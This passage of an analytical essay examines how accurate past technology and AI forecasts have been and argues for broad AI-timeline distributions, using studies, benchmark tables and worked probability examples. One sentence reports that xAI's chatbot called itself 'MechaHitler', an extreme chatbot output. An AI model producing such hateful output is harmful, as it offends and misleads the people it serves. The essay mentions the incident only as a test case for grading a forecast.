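The errors clustered by field. The four best-rated items were cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. The four worst-rated were two kinds of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap ballistic missile defence. According to the summary in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributes the difference to the fact that computing and communication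 had already been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967; forecasters had no such trend to extend for human hibernation.

### Why one study finds 76% and another 14%

Kott and Perconti reported much better results for forecasters in their own study. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts in the fields they knew, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The gap resembles the one Albright found and is unlikely to be due to chance.

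The lowest-scoring group, weapons fired at targets in plain view, averaged 0.50, partly because Kott and Perconti's list includes forecasts that contradict each other. One is that combat aircraft will carry lasers that can destroy other aircraft, while another is that no ground or air platform will have laser weapons. Two others contradict each other about electromagnetic guns. These pairs make up four of the nine forecasts in the group, and at least two of the four had to be wrong.

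Fye and colleagues (2013), whom Kott and Perconti cite, found far lower success rates. About 38% of technology forecasts succeeded when they looked up to ten years ahead, and only 14% when they looked further. Much of the difference between that 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76% comes from what each team counted as success. Fye and colleagues used forecasts that named a year, and counted one as successful only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. An event forecast for 15 years ahead had to happen between 10.5 and 19.5 years after the forecast. Kott and Perconti accepted a technology if anyone in the world had a tested prototype, a product for sale or an experimental unit in the field by 2020, even if one had existed since 2001.

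So both results can be right. People seem to be fairly good at naming things that will exist within a generation but poor at saying when they will arrive. The 14% figure is more relevant for predicting when AI will pass some milestone.

Kott and Perconti also mention a smaller test. In 1981, researchers sorted 18 scenarios for mental health care into nine that would happen within 30 years and nine that would not, and they got 13 right (72%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

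### Forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

None of these studies can test calibration properly, because the forecasters mostly gave no probabilities, or the graders removed them. Kott and Perconti, for example, changed statements such as "X may be available if research succeeds" to "X will be available".

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) evaluates forecasts that were given as probabilities. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered questions about secessions and border changes. By 2022 the last 25-year forecasts had come due, and the team computed Brier (squared-error) scores, on which zero is perfect and a forecaster who always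 says 50% gets 0.25.

| Brier score over 25 years | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the topic | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Giving every case the true base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The forecasters beat the base-rate rule even though the rule used the number of countries that would change status by 2022, which nobody could have known in 1997. On nuclear weapons, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country did go nuclear within 25 years, and 9% to the others. One of the 1997 forecasters wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring that they had nuclear weapons and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

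This is better than Tetlock had expected. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes him as writing in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky guess. But the new evidence is thin. The specialists' success rests on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and being a specialist didn't help with forecasts about borders. Tetlock and his co-authors chose topics on which change is slow and rare to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to easy questions in a calm period. Nuclear weapons had also existed for decades by 1988, so the forecasters had to judge which governments would build one, which is a different problem from judging when somebody will invent something.

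### AI forecasts that were too slow

Recent AI forecasts cover shorter periods but are closer to the present question. The 2022 tournament that supplied Narayanan and Kapoor's extinction figures put 172 questions to 169 people. Some were experts on various threats, and others were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions. So far, 38 of the questions have answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to four AI results that later happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

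| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results are weaker evidence than they look, because they could all have the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. Still, someone who relied on the superforecasters would have been badly prepared for the AI of 2025.

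The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. So the participants did not underestimate technology in general, and adjusting all their forecasts toward faster progress would have made the climate ones worse.

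Individual participants' forecasts were also no more accurate than predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to its questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still not clearly better than extending the trend.

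The institute's later expert panel made a similar error. Its median forecast for a hard coding benchmark was a score of 14%, and a model has since scored 33%.

People who expect fast progress have forecast AI benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

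| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
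| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Even this group underestimated revenue by half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but according to Epoch AI, that explains only part of the error. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents assumed it would grow two- to threefold. They also overestimated public concern by a factor of three.

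### AI forecasts that were too fast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate programming early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. Early in 2026 the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with events and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group later revised this to about 75%.

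The overall result depends a good deal on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the group averaged by category to keep computing from dominating. A plain average over the 15 would have given 75% even before the revision, and their median was 84%. METR's time horizon, measured at 80% success, advanced at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph that readers saw, because the graph contained an error. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast.

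Some of the shortfall existed when the scenario was published. The AI Futures Project now thinks that the scenario's estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025 was too high. METR's trial, which found that AI tools slowed software developers down, had not yet come out. Because the estimate started too high, later progress looked slower than it was.

The group calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events of 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same calculation at the revised figure of 75% gives August 2027 to the end of 2028, so the last of those events would come about half a year earlier. The group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the dates back again.

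A scenario can predict events too early even if the people who wrote it weren't overconfident. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Events should come later than a median forecast half of the time. He also says that adding detail makes a story less likely to be right as a whole, and that they accepted this in order to offer concrete hypotheses. A grader would need the group's forecast intervals to judge whether it was overconfident, and a single storyline doesn't provide them.

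On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. The question is still open, so this shift does not yet show that the earlier date was wrong.

### Carlini's readers and their 90% intervals

Forecasters can show that they are overconfident before anyone knows the answer. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) looked at the 90% ranges his readers gave for the questions described earlier. One question asked what share of human participants the best AI would beat in a well-known programming contest. Readers could have answered "0 to 100%", but most gave narrow ranges in different places, so at least half of the ranges will miss the answer, whatever it is.

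Carlini found the same overconfidence on all of his questions, both among readers who expected AI to take everyone's job and among those who thought it was a fad.

The questions are about 2027 and 2030, so the forecasts can't be fully graded yet. But Carlini noted in February 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had probably already beaten 90% of contestants. If so, every range on the programming question that ended below 90% turned out to be wrong within a few months.

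### Weaknesses of the record

Several features of these studies make forecasters look better or worse than they were. The most obvious is vague wording. Albright's panel agreed about the forecast of satellite broadcasts but not about the forecast of "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which could describe many things. A precise forecast may also become impossible to check. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a quantity that an agency stops measuring reliably. In the 2025 survey, respondents gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, but in April OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework.

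Graders can also be lenient. Besides their average of 0.76, Kott and Perconti give a figure of 89%, which they reach by counting a forecast as correct if it concerned a line of research that had made progress and was still being funded. A forecast about a weapon could therefore count as correct even if the weapon didn't exist. The AI Futures Project judged its own scenario, which said that chatbots would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 without a user's prompting. xAI's chatbot then called itself "MechaHitler". The group lists this as a potential counterexample but doesn't say whether the prediction was wrong.

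Lists of graded forecasts also leave out developments that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, since an army that fails to foresee a weapon may suffer as much as one that prepares for the wrong weapon. For example, *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that observers in general, including MIRI, failed to predict the rise of large language models.

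Successful forecasts are also more likely to become famous, which makes forecasting look more reliable than it is. Kokotajlo became known for a 2021 essay about the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got it all right, then lists exceptions. The essay predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The essay is remarkable even so, but people still read it because it did well. If 1,000 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about one would get all ten right, and nobody would hear of the rest. Kokotajlo's essay had too much correct detail to be luck alone. But the best forecaster out of many has usually been lucky as well as skilful, so that person's next forecast will probably be less accurate.

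The most serious problem for forecasts about AI decades from now is that skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasting. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument in the 2022 tournament settled little. Participants' accuracy on the questions that have since resolved had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it is little help in deciding whom to believe. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

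Practice with short-range forecasts can teach bad habits. Expecting things to change more slowly than people think is a good rule for next year's events, but may be a poor one for the next thirty years. *Hurdles* gives the example of a world where a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year. Until one starts, a forecaster who always says 0% has a better record than one who always says 2%. If the pandemic comes after 49 quiet years, their total Brier scores are 1.00 and 0.98 (lower is better), so the forecaster who said 0% still looks nearly as good. The log score would give that forecaster an infinite penalty, which is why Tetlock and his co-authors recommend it for forecasts of catastrophes.

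### How wide an interval should be

Kahn and Wiener were about 90% sure of things that came true 45% of the time, and at most half of the 90% ranges on Carlini's programming question can be right. These may be unusually bad cases, but they suggest that a forecaster with no record of her own could start by treating her 90% range as having a 50% chance of containing the answer. If errors follow a bell curve, she would have to make that range 1.9 times as wide for it to have an 80% chance.

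Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster thinks some AI milestone is ten years away and is 90% sure it will take between 5 and 20 years. Each end of that range differs from her best guess by a factor of two. It makes sense to widen the range by multiplying and dividing, rather than by adding and subtracting years, because a milestone expected in ten years can arrive thirty years late but not thirty years early. Raising the factor of two to the power of 1.9 gives about 3.7, so her 80% interval runs from 2.7 to 37 years, or roughly from 2029 to 2064.

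The figures from Fye and colleagues provide a rough check on her factor of 3.7. The check assumes that the ratio of the actual wait to the forecast wait follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that events take twice as long as forecast about as often as they take half as long. If 38% of forecasts fall within 30% of the forecast wait, an 80% interval has to run from 0.45 to 2.2 times that wait. If only 14% do, as with forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead, it has to run from about 0.1 to 9.5 times the wait. An event forecast for 15 years from now would then have an 80% interval from 2028 to the 2160s. That is probably too wide, because some of the failed forecasts may be for technologies that never arrived, and a forecaster should give "never" its own probability instead of widening the interval to account for it. Her factor lies between 2.2 and 9.5.

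Earlier forecasts missed in both directions, which is a reason to widen a forecast's interval on both sides, not to shift it. Superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics and overestimated how fast hydrogen would develop. The people who expected the most from AI overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated revenue growth. A forecaster who moved her dates earlier after the Olympiad result, or later after the grading of *AI 2027*, was responding to evidence about the speed of AI progress. Neither case showed a constant bias that she could correct for in her next forecast.

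Some forecasters can justify narrower intervals. The nuclear specialists could. A review of futurists by the blogger Dan Luu, quoted in *Hurdles*, found that the relatively accurate ones knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from their past errors, while the poor ones applied one big idea to everything. Narrower intervals also suit nearer-term questions about things people already measure. In the 2025 survey, a range of 20 percentage points either side of the median forecast would have contained the outcome on all four benchmarks scored in per cent, though only just for Cybench.

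## Why near-certainty is rarely justified in either direction

A forecaster can claim to be very uncertain and still be overconfident. In his December 2023 blog post *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls a 2009 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Aaronson had said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI but had no idea how long it would take. His "uncertainty was in the exponent", and for all he knew it might take thousands of years. By 2023 he thought he should have taken more seriously the possibility that AI would start to transform civilisation within a decade.

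Aaronson had considered his 2009 answer radically uncertain. He later decided that he had demanded proof only from people who expected a dramatic change, and none from people who expected things to stay the same. Nobody could show him a trend that led to human-level AI by a particular year, so in practice he assumed that it wasn't coming. He thinks most of the world made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020.

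Taking uncertainty in the exponent literally gives a different forecast. Suppose that in 2009 Aaronson had spread his probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from one year to 10,000 years. He would have given a 25% chance to each of the ranges 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and 1,000–10,000 years, and a 29% chance to human-level AI by 2024. As with Erdil's estimate, the result depends on where the range begins. If it begins at ten years, the chance falls to 6%, which would still have been a good reason to watch the field closely.

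In partial defense of his record, Aaronson points out that Yudkowsky didn't expect progress to come from making neural networks larger either, and that few AI experts did. The futurist Ray Kurzweil came closer, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson doubted he had a sound method. Aaronson still knows of no principle that would have let him predict the boom. When the evidence arrived, he changed his mind and took a position at OpenAI. He also recalls wondering in 2014 why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the internet, and assuming that the experts had a good reason.

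This is a fair answer to the charge that he failed to predict the boom. But he didn't need to be able to predict it to give it a 10% or 20% chance. He only needed to have no good reason to rule it out. One commenter replied that the 2009 answer is still correct, because nothing shows that superhuman AI is close. It's true that nobody knows when it will arrive, but that means it could be soon as well as far off.

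### Rutherford's "never" and Simon's "soon"

People who warn against overconfidence often cite Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933, he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking "moonshine". Physicists ran the first nuclear reactor nine years later.

The original reports make Rutherford look better. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes The Times of 12 September 1933, which shows that he was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. A single collision could release more energy than the proton carried, but on average the process used more energy than it produced. He was right about that, and the post calls his remark perfectly reasonable in context. But his conclusion covered the transformation of atoms in general. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933),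 a report of the meeting in the journal Nature signed "A. F.", gives only this general conclusion. It also says that neutrons will certainly prove a powerful research tool. Nuclei don't repel neutrons, because neutrons have no electric charge, and within months the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a chain reaction driven by them.

Rutherford had a sound argument against one method of releasing the atom's energy, but he dismissed them all. His dismissal is one of the best-known failed forecasts in science, though he may not have believed it. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he dreaded the weapon that would follow. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that he feared people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace.

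Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, made the opposite mistake. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, as quoted in RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020). He had made bold claims earlier with his colleague Allen Newell. A speech they wrote gave *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, its title. In a 1958 paper, they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the reading list for University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, almost forty years later.

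RealClearHistory suggests that Simon may have been wrong only about the timing. But for someone choosing a career in 1965, the twenty-year deadline was the useful part of the forecast. The same article quotes Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, who wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. This was true at the time, but a reader who took it as a forecast would have been wrong too.

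These cases show that experts make both mistakes, but not which mistake is more common, because people choose striking examples, as they do with stories about trends that continued or changed course. A claim that something will happen within twenty years can be checked at the end of that period, whereas a claim that it will never happen can be proved wrong at any time but can't be confirmed. Someone who said in 1933 that nobody would build a perpetual-motion machine has been right for over ninety years, but the prediction still isn't counted as a success.

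A systematic collection of forecasts is better evidence than individual examples. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts after encountering the view that the field has repeatedly overhyped itself. Armstrong and Sotala compiled 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. But a collection of dated predictions leaves out everyone who said "never" or refused to name a year, so it can't show whether enthusiasts or sceptics are wrong more often.

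### Ten steps to less than 1%

Some extreme forecasts come from careful arithmetic. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges gave probabilities between about 10% and 45%. It defines "transformative AGI" as machines that do almost all valuable work for at most $25 an hour and are already in wide use by 2043. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and both writers still think such machines are fairly likely by 2100.

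They list ten things that must all go right. Each probability in the table assumes that everything above it has already gone right.

| Requirement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| Machines can acquire skills faster than people do | 40% |
| An hour of human-level work costs under $25 to compute | 16% |
| Good robots become cheap and common | 60% |
| Industry builds enough chip factories and power plants | 46% |
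| Governments don't stop it | 70% |
| The AIs themselves don't cause a delay | 90% |
| No war prevents it | 70% |
| No pandemic prevents it | 90% |
| No economic depression prevents it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. A reader who dismisses the risk of war, regulation and the rest would still get only 1.1% from the five technical requirements.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number. Ten steps that are each 60% likely have a combined probability of 0.6%, although no single step looks unlikely. For the product to reach 10%, the typical step would have to be about 79% likely.

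Multiplication is correct if every probability really does take the earlier successes into account, but this is hard to do. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether AGI is an easy problem or a hard one, and considers both equally likely. If it is easy, every step has a 90% chance. If it is hard, every step has a 30% chance. Any step considered by itself then has a 60% chance, but the chance that all ten succeed is:

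½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.3¹⁰ = 17%

This is almost thirty times the 0.6% she gets by giving all ten steps a 60% chance and multiplying. That method ignores the fact that each success is evidence that the problem is easy. After one success, "easy" is three times as likely as "hard", which raises the chance of the next step to 75%. Further successes raise it to 84%, then 88%, and on towards 90%. If she starts with 60% for the first step and multiplies these updated chances for the other nine, she gets 17% again.

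Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They say that their figures are conditional, and that in a world approaching transformative AGI they expect much cheaper chips and much faster factory construction than otherwise. They also think that success can make later steps harder. Russia, for example, might start a war if it saw the United States about to gain an overwhelming advantage, and frightened voters might demand regulation. So whether linked steps make the product too low depends on whether the links that help later steps are stronger than those that hinder them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered both kinds, but they may still have misjudged their sizes.

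The 16% for computing cost is easier to challenge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base it on their estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They calculate that today's hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain, and expect it to close at most about two of those five within 15 years. Erdil's estimate is 10¹⁵, five or six orders of magnitude lower, which would eliminate the gap. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are 80% sure that an AGI's needs lie within four orders of magnitude of their brain estimate. If they split the remaining 20% evenly between higher and lower needs, they give needs as low as Erdil's figure at most a 10% chance.

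An AI that needs less computation also needs fewer chips, so the same unknown affects how many factories and power plants are needed. Setting both probabilities to 95% and leaving the other eight unchanged raises the product to about 5%. A reader who finds Erdil's figure as plausible as the paper's should end up above 2.5%. That is still a low probability for transformative AGI by 2043, but several times higher than the paper's.

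The whole method may also be wrong. Suppose a reader would have estimated 25% without seeing the ten steps. If she is 90% sure that the method is sound, her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 25%, or 2.9%. To stay below 1%, she must be more than 97% sure of the method, and few arguments about the next two decades deserve that much trust. The same calculation would lower the estimate of an enthusiast whose model gives a 99% chance of AGI by 2043.

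### Other routes, and how long they take

*Technology Forecasting*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, objects in general to lists of necessary steps. A fatal flaw in one design rules out only that design, while a technology fails only if every possible design fails. Engineers who wanted to fly could use balloons, propellers, jets or rockets instead of copying a bird's wing. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, simultaneously pursued several ways of producing fissile material because any one of them would be enough.

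Having a second route to each step can greatly raise the chance of overall success. If each of ten independent steps has a 60% chance by one route, all ten succeed about 0.6% of the time. Adding a second, independent route with the same chance raises each step's chance to 84% and the chance that all ten succeed to 17%. The routes have to be independent, though, and two designs for a cheap robot that both need the same unavailable battery are barely better than one. An estimate will be too low if a pessimist treats linked steps as independent, and too high if an optimist makes that mistake about routes.

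Gwern accepts that one obstacle can be decisive if a law of physics forbids the goal, or if every route requires the same difficult step. He compares two ways of producing human genomes selected for many desirable traits. Iterated embryo selection requires scientists to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm repeatedly, and probably only one procedure for this will work. Genome synthesis assembles the DNA directly, and several techniques can do that, so Gwern would bet on synthesis even though embryo selection has a head start.

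Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided Gwern's objection by making their steps general. "Researchers find the algorithms", for example, doesn't specify which algorithms. They make one narrow assumption, which they defend at length, that any transformative AGI by 2043 will run on ordinary transistors from very expensive factories. That is reasonable over two decades, since a replacement for the transistor would need new factories too. Removing the step about robots raises the product of the probabilities only from 0.4% to 0.7%, though that step seems less necessary, because machines that did all office work would transform the economy without robots.

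Gwern's argument is better at showing that people will build something eventually than that they will build it by a given date. He suggests extending trends by twenty years, which he calls a minor timing error in the long run. For a question asked in 2023 about 2043, an error that large would be enough to change the answer. Many of his examples are also projects that succeeded, so they don't show how often a goal with several promising routes goes unachieved for decades.

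Knowing that a technology can be built can make people overconfident in the other direction, about how soon it will arrive. Suppose a project has five successive steps, all certain to succeed, and each step is equally likely to take one year or three, independently of the others. An enthusiast who imagines each step going smoothly expects to finish in five years. She is right that the project will succeed, but the chance of finishing that soon is only ½⁵, or about 3%, and the average time is ten years.

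Some steps in a technology's development may also lose their funding. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) gives the example of space travel in the 1960s. NASA's share of the United States federal budget was 0.1% in 1958. It grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and by the end of the decade astronauts had landed on the Moon. An intelligent observer could have expected a lunar base and people on Mars soon afterwards. Instead, NASA's share of the budget halved within about five years of its peak and never recovered. As of March 2025, nobody had walked on the Moon since 1972.

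Gwern also cites the Apollo programme as a goal that people reached because they had several routes to it. Both accounts are accurate. Apollo met its deadline, but anyone who expected progress to continue at the same rate was wrong for half a century, mainly because the money ran out.

Carlini sees a similar risk for AI. The most expensive language model cost tens of thousands of dollars to train in 2019 and tens of millions in 2024. Another thousandfold increase would bring the cost of a single model to tens of billions, and investors would have to expect a very large return. In 2025 he doubted that they would provide hundreds of billions or trillions without seeing clear benefits.

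### What overconfidence costs

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 10% has an expected log score of:

0.1 × 2.30 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.33

A forecaster who says 1% when 10% is right scores 4.61 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.47. Lower scores are better, and her overconfidence raises hers by an average of 0.14 per question. Saying 99% when 90% is right raises it by the same amount.

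A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to events that have a 10% chance of happening usually won't notice her mistake. Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and she scores slightly better than a forecaster who said 10%. With ten such questions, there is a 35% chance that none of the events happens. Under the logarithmic score, where lower is better, her total is then 0.10 against 1.05, and she looks much the better forecaster. If one event happens, her total is 4.70 against 3.25. Overconfident forecasters therefore tend to look better during a short run of successes, until the first surprise.

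A bet shows how overconfidence can lead to losses. Someone who thinks an event has a 1% chance of happening should be glad to sell $2 tickets that pay $100 if it does, since she expects to pay out only $1 per ticket. If the true chance is 10%, she pays out an average of $10 per ticket and loses an average of $8.

The opposite mistake, saying 10% when 1% is right, worsens the expected log score by 0.07 per question, about half as much as saying 1% when 10% is right. Someone who thinks 1% and 10% are equally likely to be correct gets the best expected score by saying 5.5%, the ordinary average, rather than the geometric midpoint of about 3%. This is why a small doubt about an argument can change an extreme probability so much. The log score measures only accuracy, though. A government that has to pay for every false alarm may have reasons to mind one mistake more than the other, but those reasons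 should affect its choice of action and not its forecast.

### Ord's case for broad distributions

Ord argued in 2026 that people should have broad timelines for AI rather than short or long ones. One reason is that well-informed people disagree about when AI will transform the world. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in February 2025 that AI would be like a country of highly intelligent people "almost certainly no later than 2030". Erdil's median forecast for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that most people who disagree are mistaken, but Ord points out that when two equally capable people disagree, each is the one who sees things more clearly about half the time.

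His other reason is that many of these experts have broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo is famous for expecting AI soon, but he gives only a 27% chance that an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive by 2028, the peak of his forecast. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

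Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms into a 28% chance of arrival during the present term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. He imagines a policymaker summarizing this as "no idea when it will happen", and thinks that is closer to the truth than "in four years", though it understates how informative the forecast is. It leaves out a lot, since Kokotajlo gives a 63% chance of arrival before 2033, an estimate many AI researchers would reject.

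How far a forecaster should move toward a colleague who disagrees depends on how likely she thinks the colleague is to be right. Suppose she gives a 90% chance of some milestone by 2030 and an equally capable colleague gives 10%. If she thinks one of the two figures is right and each is equally likely to be, she should say 50%. If she thinks she is twice as likely to be right, she should say 63%. To stay at 85%, she has to think she is 15 times as likely to be right. Hardly anyone's record justifies that. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was also almost unrelated to views about the long run.

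A forecaster can still challenge the premise that the experts are equals, because it describes them before anyone has examined their arguments. If she finds a specific error in an argument, she can give its conclusion less weight. For example, once METR had measured an AI at 16 hours, she could give less weight to a curve that levels off at about three. She should be more skeptical of errors that she finds only in arguments she dislikes. She also has some choice over whom to count as equals. Few people who write about AI timelines think the topic is a waste of time, so the choice of reference class affects the answer here too.

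Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different events. Kokotajlo's figures concern cognitive tasks, Erdil's concern remote work, and Ord's concern a transformation of the world. People who agreed completely about the future could still give different dates for these events.

When people reach similar conclusions from separate evidence, pooling their opinions can justify a more confident forecast than any of them would make alone. Suppose two doctors start from even odds that a patient has an infection. Each runs a different, independent test and concludes that the chance is 80%. Each result multiplies the odds by 4, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, and a third doctor who hears both opinions should be more confident than either of them. But most AI forecasters read the same charts and one another's essays, so agreement among several of them is closer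 to one test result than to several.

The method of averaging opinions can matter more than the opinions. Aaronson once arrived at a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI by a method he presented as a joke. He took the geometric mean of about 50%, which his friends in one camp might consider sane, and about 0.1%, which his other friends might accept. An ordinary average gives 25%, and it is the right one for somebody who thinks one camp's figure is correct but has no idea which. For that person, a 50% chance of a 50% risk is already a 25% risk, however low the other camp's figure is.

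Averaging narrow forecasts also doesn't always give a sensible broad one. If one expert is sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032 and another is sure of 2045 to 2055, their average gives almost no chance to 2038, though neither has a reason to think that year especially unlikely compared with the years on either side. A forecaster should leave some probability that both are wrong. This problem mostly disappears with distributions as wide as Kokotajlo's and Ord's, because they overlap.

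Ord's conclusion holds despite these objections, though disagreement supports it less directly than he suggests. The speed at which opinions have changed also supports it. Ord reports that the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. People whose opinions moved that far had either received a great deal of new information or started out too sure of themselves, and either is a good reason not to be certain of today's figure.

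### A forecast built from three scenarios

A forecaster can average predictions based on different explanations of what is happening, rather than predictions from different people. She may not know whether the current trend in AI will continue, but she can say what she would expect if it did. In this invented example, she considers three scenarios for human-level AI.

| Scenario | Weight | Arrival within 5 years | Arrival within 20 years |
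|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| The trend slows | 35% | 15% | 75% |
| Progress requires a new idea | 25% | 5% | 20% |

To find the overall chance within five years, she multiplies each scenario's weight by its chance of arrival and adds the results:

0.40 × 70% + 0.35 × 15% + 0.25 × 5% = 34.5%

The same calculation for twenty years gives 69%. So she puts the chance of arrival at 35% within five years, another 35% between five and twenty, and 31% later or never. Her forecast is broad even though she was fairly confident about what would happen in each scenario.

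Suppose a colleague persuades the forecaster that language models lack something essential, and she moves 20 percentage points of weight from "the trend continues" to "progress requires a new idea". The chance falls to 22% within five years and 54% within twenty. Her opinion about how AI works has changed a lot, but "soon" and "much later" both remain serious possibilities. Two people who held her old and new forecasts might argue fiercely, even though each would give the outcome the other favors a substantial chance.

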